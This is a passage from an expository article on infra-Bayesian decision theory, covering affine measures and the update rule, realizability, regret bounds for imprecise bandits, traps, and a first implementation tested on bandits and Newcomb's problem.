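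Now the coin comes up heads. Both rules gave this a probability of one half, so updating each by Bayes's rule leaves both in the set. In the worst case, saying "heads" now earns 0.1 and saying "tails" earns 0, so the agent abandons its plan and says "heads". If the coin had come up tails, it would have said "tails". It therefore ends up following the plan of saying what the coin shows, which it had valued at 0.3. Before the flip, it would have given up almost 0.2 of reward to stop itself from reconsidering.

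The agent goes wrong because, once it has seen heads, it drops the tails branch from its calculation. In that branch, its plan would have earned 1 under the copy rule but only 0.5 under the reverse rule.

### Affine measures

Kosoy and Appel fix this by adding two numbers to each distribution. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale and b is an offset, with neither number below zero. It gives a reward f the value

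λ E_μ[f] + b.

After an update, the scale reflects the probability μ assigned to the observation. The offset holds the expected reward from the branches that the observation ruled out. The agent can no longer reach those branches, but it still needs their expected reward under each distribution to keep comparing plans as it did at the start.

An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of affine measures, and its lower expectation is the smallest value that any of them gives. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, constant rewards of 0 and 1 must have lower expectations of 0 and 1 respectively. The full definition also adds every point that never changes a minimum, so that sets that give the same values in all cases count as the same infradistribution. To allow this, the general theory lets measures have negative parts if the offset is large enough to cover them. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement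 Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) do without negative parts and store only the corner points of the set, since a minimum always occurs at one of them.

A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, and an ordinary probability distribution is a credal set with one member.

### Deriving the update rule

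Let L equal 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for all others. Let g be the reward that the agent's plan earns on the outcomes that the observation rules out, and let f be the reward on those that remain. Write m for λμ, and m(f) for λE_μ[f]. Before the observation, the whole plan is worth

min over (m, b) of { m(Lf) + m((1 − L)g) + b }.

The agent should rank the possible choices of f in the same way after the observation as before. This will happen if each updated pair gives f exactly the value inside the brackets. The last two terms do not depend on f, so they can go into the offset:

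(m, b) becomes (mL, b + m((1 − L)g)).

Here mL is m after setting everything outside the observation to zero. This step only regroups the terms of the original sum, so it cannot change the agent's ranking of plans.

The new set needs rescaling to be an infradistribution. Let c₀ be its lower expectation when f is 0 everywhere, and c₁ its lower expectation when f is 1 everywhere. The rescaling subtracts c₀ from every offset, then divides every scale and offset by c₁ − c₀. Every pair gets the same shift and division, so the ranking again does not change.

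In the coin game, the agent plans to say "tails" if the coin shows tails. After heads, each rule has a scale of 0.5. The offset is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the copy rule and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the reverse rule. The two choices now have these values:

| | Copy rule | Reverse rule | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Say "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

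These are the values from before the flip, and the agent keeps to its plan. Rescaling with c₀ = 0.25 and c₁ = 0.75 changes the lower expectations to 0.1 and 0.5. After rescaling, the offset is 0.5 for the copy rule and 0 for the reverse rule.

For a single distribution μ with no initial offset, c₀ is μ((1 − L)g), and c₁ is larger by μ(L), the probability of the observation. Subtracting c₀ removes the offset that the update adds, and dividing by μ(L) leaves μL/μ(L), which is Bayes's rule. A Bayesian agent can therefore ignore the utility its plan would have produced if the observation had not occurred. With two or more distributions, the offsets usually differ, and subtracting the same number from all of them does not remove the differences.

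*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* shows that when g is zero, the update simplifies to Bayes's theorem for each distribution separately, apart from a shared scaling factor. But the agent then does not care about the branches it is no longer on, so in the coin game it would say "heads" again.

### What the scale and the offset do with evidence

Conditioning each distribution separately also discards information about how well each one predicted the observation. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, one distribution gives an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gives it only 0.01, yet separate conditioning weights the two equally afterward.

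Suppose the agent's plan would have earned 0.6 if the observation had not occurred, and the agent now chooses between two actions. The first earns 0.5 under the better predictor and nothing under the worse one. The second earns 0.1 under the better predictor and 1 under the worse one. Conditioning each distribution separately gives lower expectations of 0 and 0.1, so the agent takes the second action. The infra-Bayesian update gives the better predictor a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.3, and the worse one a scale of 0.01 and an offset of 0.594. Before rescaling, the lower expectation is 0.55 for the first action and 0.35 for the second, so the agent takes the first, which is the better action under the distribution that predicted well.

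This depends on the 0.6. If the plan would have earned nothing without the observation, both offsets are zero and the lower expectations are 0 and 0.01, so the agent takes the second action instead. An infra-Bayesian agent's updated belief depends on its reward function and plan as well as on the evidence. Two agents that start with the same set and see the same data can end with different infradistributions because they have different reward functions, which cannot happen to two Bayesians with the same prior.

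A reader of the sequence asked why the agent in the coin game should care what its earlier self preferred. Once it has seen heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing. Kosoy answered that people could ask the same about Bayes's rule, since priors are subjective and nothing forces an agent to keep its old one. Kosoy thinks consistency matters for learning algorithms because the guarantees researchers want to prove are stated relative to the prior.

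### A prior over sets

An infra-Bayesian agent normally has many hypotheses, each an infradistribution, and gives them ordinary prior weights. To value a plan, it finds the plan's lower expectation, or worst-case value, under each hypothesis and takes the weighted average of the results. When an observation arrives, the agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by c₁ − c₀, which takes the place of the probability of the observation.

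An infra-Bayesian agent finds an action's lower expectation under each hypothesis, which is the lowest expected reward the hypothesis allows, and averages these values by the probability it gives each hypothesis. This answers a common objection to worst-case reasoning, that the agent will consider only catastrophes because something terrible is always possible. Suppose the agent gives 95 per cent to an ordinary game in which two actions earn 0.6 and 0.4, and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that anything may happen, including a meteor strike. Under the second hypothesis, both actions have a lower expectation of 0. The averages are 0.57 and 0.38, so the agent picks the first action, as it would have without the second hypothesis. A hypothesis affects the choice only if some actions have a better worst case than others under it.

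### What has to be true

Appel and Kosoy say an environment is consistent with a hypothesis if, for every possible history and action, the real distribution of the next observation belongs to the set the hypothesis gives for that action. The real distribution can change from step to step and depend on everything the agent has done so far. Realizability then requires the true environment to be consistent with at least one hypothesis in the class.

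Several hypotheses can be true at once, unlike in the Bayesian case, where two different distributions cannot both be the source of the data. For example, one hypothesis might require only that the odd-numbered bits be 0 and another only that every tenth bit be 1, and a sequence can satisfy both. An agent with low regret against every hypothesis in its class earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Regret here is the shortfall from the maximin value of a true hypothesis, not from what the best policy for the true environment would earn.

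### Whether the assumption has only moved up a level

If the agent's set of probability distributions does not contain the true one, the agent has no guarantee about how well it will do. Suppose it believes that each odd bit has at least a 99 per cent chance of being 0, when the real chance is 95 per cent. It buys a 97-cent ticket that pays $1 if an odd bit is 0. The agent expects to gain at least 2 cents but loses 2 cents on average, much as the Bayesian with the wrong coin did.

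Widening the set makes it more likely to contain the truth but weakens the guarantee. If the agent allows for any chance of at least 90 per cent, its set contains the truth. It now refuses the ticket at 97 cents, but buys it at 80 cents with a guaranteed average gain of 10 cents. If it allows for any chance at all, its set always contains the truth, but it never buys the ticket. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) reports a related criticism of credal sets, that too much ignorance can make learning from data impossible. It recommends sets that come close to ignorance over all distributions.

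The agent doesn't have to choose one width in advance, because it can give prior weight to all of these sets. The widest set always contains the true environment, so formal realizability holds automatically. The designer must still assume that some set containing the true environment is also narrow enough to be useful, and that the agent can learn to rely on it. This assumption is weaker than Bayesian realizability, which is the special case in which every set has one member, but a designer who makes it can still be wrong about the world.

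Kosoy defends it on computational grounds. A Bayesian agent with limited computing power has to assume that the whole world is easy to compute, which is false of an embedded agent's world. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only what the 2020 introduction calls "some easy-to-compute properties that can be exploited", and the rest of the world can be arbitrarily complex. The odd-bits sequence shows that the difference is real, since a one-line hypothesis is true of it but no distribution the agent can compute is true of it. For this reason, Appel and Kosoy seem right that realizability becomes "much weaker and more realistic". But the argument doesn't identify such properties in any real environment, or give a designer a way to tell a true set from a false one that the data have not yet contradicted.

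The cracked pressure tank shows how this could matter. It has a 40 per cent chance of bursting if the agent raises the pressure. Suppose again that no theory in the agent's class states that chance, and that leaving the pressure alone earns 0.7, while raising it earns 1 if the tank holds and 0 if it bursts. One hypothesis gives the right frequency for the warning light and allows any chance of bursting. This hypothesis is true, and an agent that relied on it would plan for the worst case and leave the pressure alone. A second hypothesis puts the chance of bursting at 1 per cent but gives the same frequency for the light, so the agent can never tell the two apart by watching the light. If the agent gives the second hypothesis 80 per cent of its prior, it values raising the pressure at 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, since the first contributes zero in its worst case. It then raises the pressure,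 and its real expected reward is 0.6, less than the 0.7 it would have earned by relying on the true hypothesis.

If the agent could repeat the experiment safely, it would soon learn to reject the second hypothesis, but a burst tank may end the experiment. Kosoy treats irreversible mistakes as a largely separate problem. She contrasts infra-Bayesianism with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which addresses such mistakes but assumes realizability.

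A set can also contain the truth and still be too loose to learn from. Appel compares two hypotheses about a coin whose flips the agent has to predict. Under one, an opponent chooses the coin's bias once, at the start. Under the other, the opponent chooses a new bias before each flip. The agent can learn to do well against the first opponent by counting heads, but it can't learn anything from past flips about what the second will do.

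Set-valued hypotheses are also used in other parts of learning theory, where they make some proofs harder. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) considers a learner whose training data come from one unknown distribution in a credal set. It defines "credal realisability" to mean that some classifier in the learner's class makes no errors under at least one distribution in the set. The standard proof for a finite class relies on the best-fitting classifier making no errors on the training data. Credal realisability does not guarantee this, because the data may come from a different distribution than the one under which some classifier makes no errors.

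The uncertainty described so far is about the environment. In the 2025 paper, the agent knows its reward function and can calculate its reward from its action and what it observes. A robot like Carey's, with a sign error in its reward formula, would maximise the worst-case value of the wrong quantity.

### What the theory takes from earlier work

Few of infra-Bayesianism's components are new. Aryal and colleagues trace the use of sets of probabilities as beliefs to Levi (1980), and name Walley (1991) as a standard foundation for reasoning with lower expectations, which Walley called lower previsions. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave axioms for preferences that follow max-min expected utility.

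In *Knightian decision theory*, Bewley doubts that such preferences capture what is interesting about Knightian uncertainty in economics. Someone with these preferences may behave much like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser unless equally well off in every state of the world. Suppose a farmer thinks the chance of rain is between 40 and 60 per cent and will be much richer if it rains. The worst case for the farmer's total wealth is a 40 per cent chance, so the farmer will value any small bet on rain just as a Bayesian who assigned rain a 40 per cent chance would. An infra-Bayesian agent's offsets have a similar effect, since they can determine which distribution is the worst.

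Kosoy says that even the update rule has a precedent. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, formulated in terms of preferences over actions and without affine measures.

Robust Markov decision processes are the closest model to infra-Bayesianism in reinforcement learning. An ordinary Markov decision process gives one distribution over next states for each state and action. The robust version, which Aryal and colleagues credit to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (both 2005), gives a set of distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one. Appel and Kosoy point out that most work on learning in such processes makes the set a ball around a central distribution and trains the agent on the centre. The centre is usually a simulator, and the ball allows for its errors. The method therefore needs an accurate simulator, and it still assumes realizability, because the learner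 must be able to represent that simulator exactly. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the agent learns directly from the real environment and does not know in advance which sets are true.

Kosoy considers the main novelty to be this combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, in which an agent has a prior over set-valued hypotheses and a theory describes which classes of them it can learn. The theory also covers environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. It is less clear how much of the general formalism such an agent needs. The 2025 paper proves its results with plain credal sets, and Kosoy has said that good learning algorithms probably matter more in practice than a good update rule.

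## What infra-Bayesian agents have been proved and shown to achieve

Results about learning agents are usually regret bounds, which limit the total reward an agent can lose over a given number of rounds. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, N, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a total regret of 10√N averages 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. If regret grows in proportion to N, the average loss does not shrink.

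The bounds for infra-Bayesian agents compare the agent's reward with the best value that a true hypothesis guarantees. Suppose that, under a true hypothesis, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and a doubtful action gives an average reward anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. The best guaranteed value is 0.5, so an agent that always takes the safe action has no regret by this measure, even if the doubtful action would give 0.9 every time. The same agent would have a regret of 0.4 in every round if its reward were compared with that of the best policy for the true environment.

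Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls this a weaker notion of regret and accepts it in order to assume less about the world. Stronger standards cannot always be met. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust Markov decision processes in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

### Learning in imprecise bandits

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses one of several arms in each round and sees the outcome. No state of the world carries over to the next round. Kosoy's hypotheses assign each arm a credal set of outcome distributions. In each round, an adversary that knows the whole history can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it has to learn about the sets from the outcomes.

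One of Kosoy's examples is an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and each route crosses a third road at its own set of lights. The expected total number of these trips is constant but unknown, and so is the expected traffic on the third road. The split between beach and cinema can change for any reason, including the light settings. In the worst split for any setting, all the residents drive through the lights where they wait longer. The benchmark is the setting with the shortest total wait under its worst split.

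Standard bandit methods do not fit this problem. Some require each setting to have a fixed distribution of outcomes. Others allow an adversary but, with infinitely many settings, require the reward to depend on the setting in a regular way. Drivers may break this requirement by suddenly changing their behaviour when a red light passes a certain length.

Kosoy's algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Among the hypotheses not yet ruled out, pick the one with the highest guaranteed value.
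2. Play that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow the list substantially.
3. Discard the hypotheses that do not fit the average outcome.

The algorithm values each hypothesis by the reward it guarantees in the worst case, then acts on the remaining hypothesis with the highest guarantee. As long as a true hypothesis remains on the list, the chosen one guarantees at least as much reward as the true one. If the arm earns that much on average, the agent has no regret, and if it earns less, the outcomes are evidence against the chosen hypothesis. This argument assumes realizability, because a true hypothesis must be on the list from the start.

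The bound covers hypotheses in which each arm's set contains every distribution that satisfies certain linear equations, such as the one that fixes the expected number of trips. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow like √N, regret is at most proportional to

(R/S) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √N.

Here Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of independent equations. The bound does not depend on the number of arms, so it applies even with infinitely many light settings. S depends on the angle at which the set of distributions satisfying the equations meets the edge of the set of all distributions. R is large when changing the hypothesis affects the predictions very unevenly. Both can be small. For example, when a doctor adjusts the monthly doses of a patient with three symptoms, one of them unpredictable, S is 1 and R is at most 12. If hypotheses that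 recommend different arms make clearly different predictions, regret grows only with the logarithm of N.

Other classes are much harder to learn. Kosoy proves that for any number of rounds N, there is a class with a two-dimensional hypothesis space on which every agent has regret proportional to N. In that class, R can be as large as about N^(3/2).

Replacing the equations with inequalities can also make learning slow. For one family of inequalities, Kosoy shows that regret must grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the number of coordinates that describe an arm. This bound is √N for D = 5 and N^0.9 for D = 21. The limitation is serious because many partial descriptions of the world are naturally inequalities, such as the claim that a robot's grip succeeds at least nine times in ten.

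### When a class is learnable

Appel and Kosoy let each action have any credal set. For their main quantity, they adapt the decision-estimation coefficient of Foster and colleagues, which measures how much an agent can lose under hypotheses that its actions fail to test.

Suppose the agent has a forecast for every action and chooses actions with probabilities p. A hypothesis M is dangerous if it guarantees much more reward than the agent expects to earn, but agrees with the forecast about the actions that p makes likely. The agent then loses reward without gathering evidence. In its simpler form, the coefficient is

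dec(ε) = min over p of max over M of { v(M) − expected reward of p under the forecast },

where v(M) is M's guaranteed value and M ranges over hypotheses whose average squared distance from the forecast is at most ε². The distance is zero when the forecast lies inside M's set, because outcomes that M allows cannot count against it. The version in their theorems also includes more distant hypotheses, with less weight.

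For example, suppose that under each hypothesis, one particular code opens a safe worth 1 and every other code earns nothing. The agent forecasts a reward of zero for every code. With a million codes, at least one has probability at most one in a million under any p, so the agent rarely tests the hypothesis that this code is correct. The coefficient stays at 1 until ε² falls below one in a million. With infinitely many codes, the coefficient never falls, and no algorithm can learn the class.

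Over T rounds, regret is at most 2T · dec(ε) plus estimation errors, with ε shrinking roughly like 1/√T when the forecasts are good. If the coefficient dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows like √T. If it shrinks only like √ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4), while the lower bound grows like √T. Despite this gap, the bounds separate learnable classes from unlearnable ones. If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good enough forecasts are possible, the average regret goes to zero at least as fast as some power of 1/T. If dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep its worst-case regret below T^q for any q less than 1.

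The forecasts come from an imaginary betting market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy take partly from Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall far outside the hypothesis's sets. Another bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate rewards. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can profit reliably for long. The forecasts must therefore move close to the sets of every true hypothesis.

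With n hypotheses, the total squared error of the market's forecasts relative to a true hypothesis is at most ln(2n/δ) with probability 1 − δ. For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, that is about 19, however many rounds there are. This bound is close to the Bayesian one and also requires a true hypothesis. If a hypothesis is false, its bettor has no guaranteed profit, so the market's forecasts are not guaranteed to be near that hypothesis.

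For Kosoy's linear bandits, the new method reduces the Z² in the bound to Z. For robust Markov decision processes with repeated episodes, it improves the growth rate of the known bound from T^(2/3) to √T. However, the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve the √T rate. Kosoy's bandit paper also leaves out computing time. This is a large gap because the theory is meant for agents with far less computing power than their world.

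### Traps

A trap is an action with consequences that the agent can never reverse. The post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two hypotheses. Under the first, one opening move leads to the highest possible reward forever and the other leads to the lowest. The second hypothesis swaps these outcomes. The agent has to move before it has any evidence. If it chooses the move that is better under the first hypothesis with probability q, its average regret is 1 − q under that hypothesis and q under the second, so its average regret is at least one half under one of them.

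No learner, infra-Bayesian or not, can do well under both hypotheses, and according to the post, neither theory explains well how to act when there may be traps. The positive results exclude traps. Bandit problems have no state that an action could damage, and in Appel and Kosoy's episodic setting every episode begins from the same state. Kosoy has also proved a result for hypotheses with finitely many hidden states, but it assumes the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the adversary does.

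A bandit hypothesis can be true of a world with traps, but it then guarantees almost nothing. Suppose that raising the pressure in the tank may burst it and end all reward. After a burst, every action earns zero, so a bandit hypothesis is true of this world only if every action's set allows a reward of zero. Such a hypothesis guarantees a value of zero, so even an agent that bursts the tank on the first day has no regret.

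### Wasting good luck

An agent that gets more reward than its hypotheses guarantee can waste the surplus and still have low regret. In one of the post's examples, with numbers added here, the agent loses 1 unit of reward when it takes a pointless action and 2 for each bad observation, and it cannot influence the observations. It takes the pointless action for as long as good and bad observations strictly alternate.

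In a world where they alternate forever, the agent loses an average of 2 per round when it could lose only 1. But a long alternation is likely only under bandit hypotheses that allow almost any observation. Under those hypotheses, even the best policy might lose about 2 per round, because every observation might be bad. The agent therefore has low regret under every bandit hypothesis even though it makes an obvious mistake forever.

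More detailed hypotheses can prevent such mistakes without describing the world completely. Suppose the bad observations come in exactly those rounds whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by any perfect square greater than 1. About 61 per cent of rounds are bad. Every ordinary probabilistic finite-state hypothesis gives this sequence a vanishing probability, so a classical learner could have low regret and still take the pointless action whenever it sees the sequence.

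A set-valued hypothesis can specify that the observation is good in every round divisible by 4 or 9 and leave the other two thirds of the rounds open. The best policy then loses at most 1.33 per round. An agent that took the pointless action throughout the square-free sequence would lose about 2.22, so it would have high regret under this hypothesis. A learner with low regret therefore cannot behave that way, even though none of its hypotheses fully describes the sequence. Infra-Bayesianism was designed to provide this kind of guarantee.

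The post still calls the general guarantees "pretty weak". Its example is somebody who has learned that a hot stove burns, then has a run of good luck that none of their hypotheses explains, and celebrates by touching the stove. One reply is that an agent with a rich enough class of hypotheses would have a reason to keep exploring anyway, since there will always be a hypothesis on which touching the stove has hidden benefits.

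The post also considers adding hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove, but the period for the average is hard to choose. A limit on the average over every hundred rounds fails in a world where good and bad spells keep getting longer, and one over the agent's whole life can take half that life to test.

### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and described it in a workshop paper in May 2026. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. As a check, they gave it a single distribution instead of a set of distributions, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

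In Aryal and colleagues' test of Knightian uncertainty, arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it loses 0.3 per round relative to the better arm. The agent is compared with Bayesian agents that are each certain that both probabilities are at particular ends of their ranges. One that is certain of 0.7 and 0.4 pulls arm 1 and can lose as much as 0.5 per round.

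This is a weak comparison, as Aryal and colleagues partly concede. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent never learns, and would stay with arm 2 however often arm 1 paid more. They defend this by arguing that the mechanism might be luring the agent towards arm 1. But the agent's only hypothesis was the full range. An agent that also had the hypothesis that arm 1 always pays at least 0.6 would have to learn to pull arm 1 to achieve low regret if that hypothesis were true.

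### Newcomb's problem

Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice in advance. In their version, the agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that always contains $1. The opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, taking only the opaque box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. Taking one box is better whenever the accuracy is above 55 per cent. The agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes, reasoning that the choice can no longer change their contents.

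The agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies using a model that included the predictor's response to each one. The experiment shows that the implementation can represent such a response, but it does not test whether an agent could learn it.

### A bandit with rare catastrophes

In the last experiment, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. These are the results for agents that always take the action they value most:

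| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. On those assumptions, each pull of that arm adds 9.6 to expected regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once and the Bayesian with the bad prior pulled it more than 60 times. That Bayesian would stop only after a catastrophe proved that the world was risky. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63 per cent.

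With these numbers, suppose a Bayesian agent knows which arm pays better and assigns probability a to the world being risky. It values that arm at 0.7 − 10a and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the trapped arm whenever a is above 4 per cent. Its prior on a risky world could therefore have been far below the true figure of 99 per cent without causing this failure.

Realizability holds in this experiment, because the Bayesian's hypothesis class contains the risky world and gives it positive probability. Aryal and colleagues call the prior of 1 per cent severely misspecified, but the experiment tests a badly chosen prior rather than a missing hypothesis. In all their experiments, they gave the infra-Bayesian agent a model that contained the truth, so none of the experiments tests the problem that motivated the theory. The trapped arm is also not a trap in the theory's sense, because an agent that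 loses 1,000 can carry on as before.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution greatly reduces its reward. It typically pulled the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. The other arm's average reward in this setting is 0.6 per round, twice as high, even counting the rare catastrophes. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that regret remains linear, so the loss continues for as long as the agent plays. This is compatible with the √N bounds because Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the true world, whereas the bounds use the guaranteed value.

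### Too cautious and too reckless

The essay *Knightian uncertainty* criticises the maximin rule for treating two kinds of uncertainty very differently. In its example, an agent does not know which of two boxes it faces. The agent assumes it faces the worse one and opens whichever of that box's drawers has the higher expected utility, even though this drawer loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. The essay concludes that such an agent is too defensive about one kind of uncertainty and as reckless as any Bayesian about the other.

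The trap bandit illustrates both criticisms. The agent assumed that the world was risky even when 99 per cent of worlds were safe. But within a risky world, it still judged the trapped arm by its average reward. If the chance of losing 1,000 had been 1 in 10,000 per pull, that average would have been 0.6 in the worst case, and the agent would have preferred the trapped arm to the safe one.

Defenders of the rule reply that a prior over hypotheses tempers the agent's caution, but the agent in the trap bandit had no prior over safe and risky worlds. If it had assigned a risky world a prior probability of 1 per cent, it would have made the same choices as the Bayesian agent, with the same results when that prior was wrong.

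A designer can also make the rule less cautious by giving some weight to the best case, but this has the same effect as choosing a smaller set. In the interval bandit, the average of the worst and best cases is 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. The worst-case rule gives the same values if the ranges are narrowed to 0.5–0.7 and 0.6–0.8, which may exclude the true probabilities.
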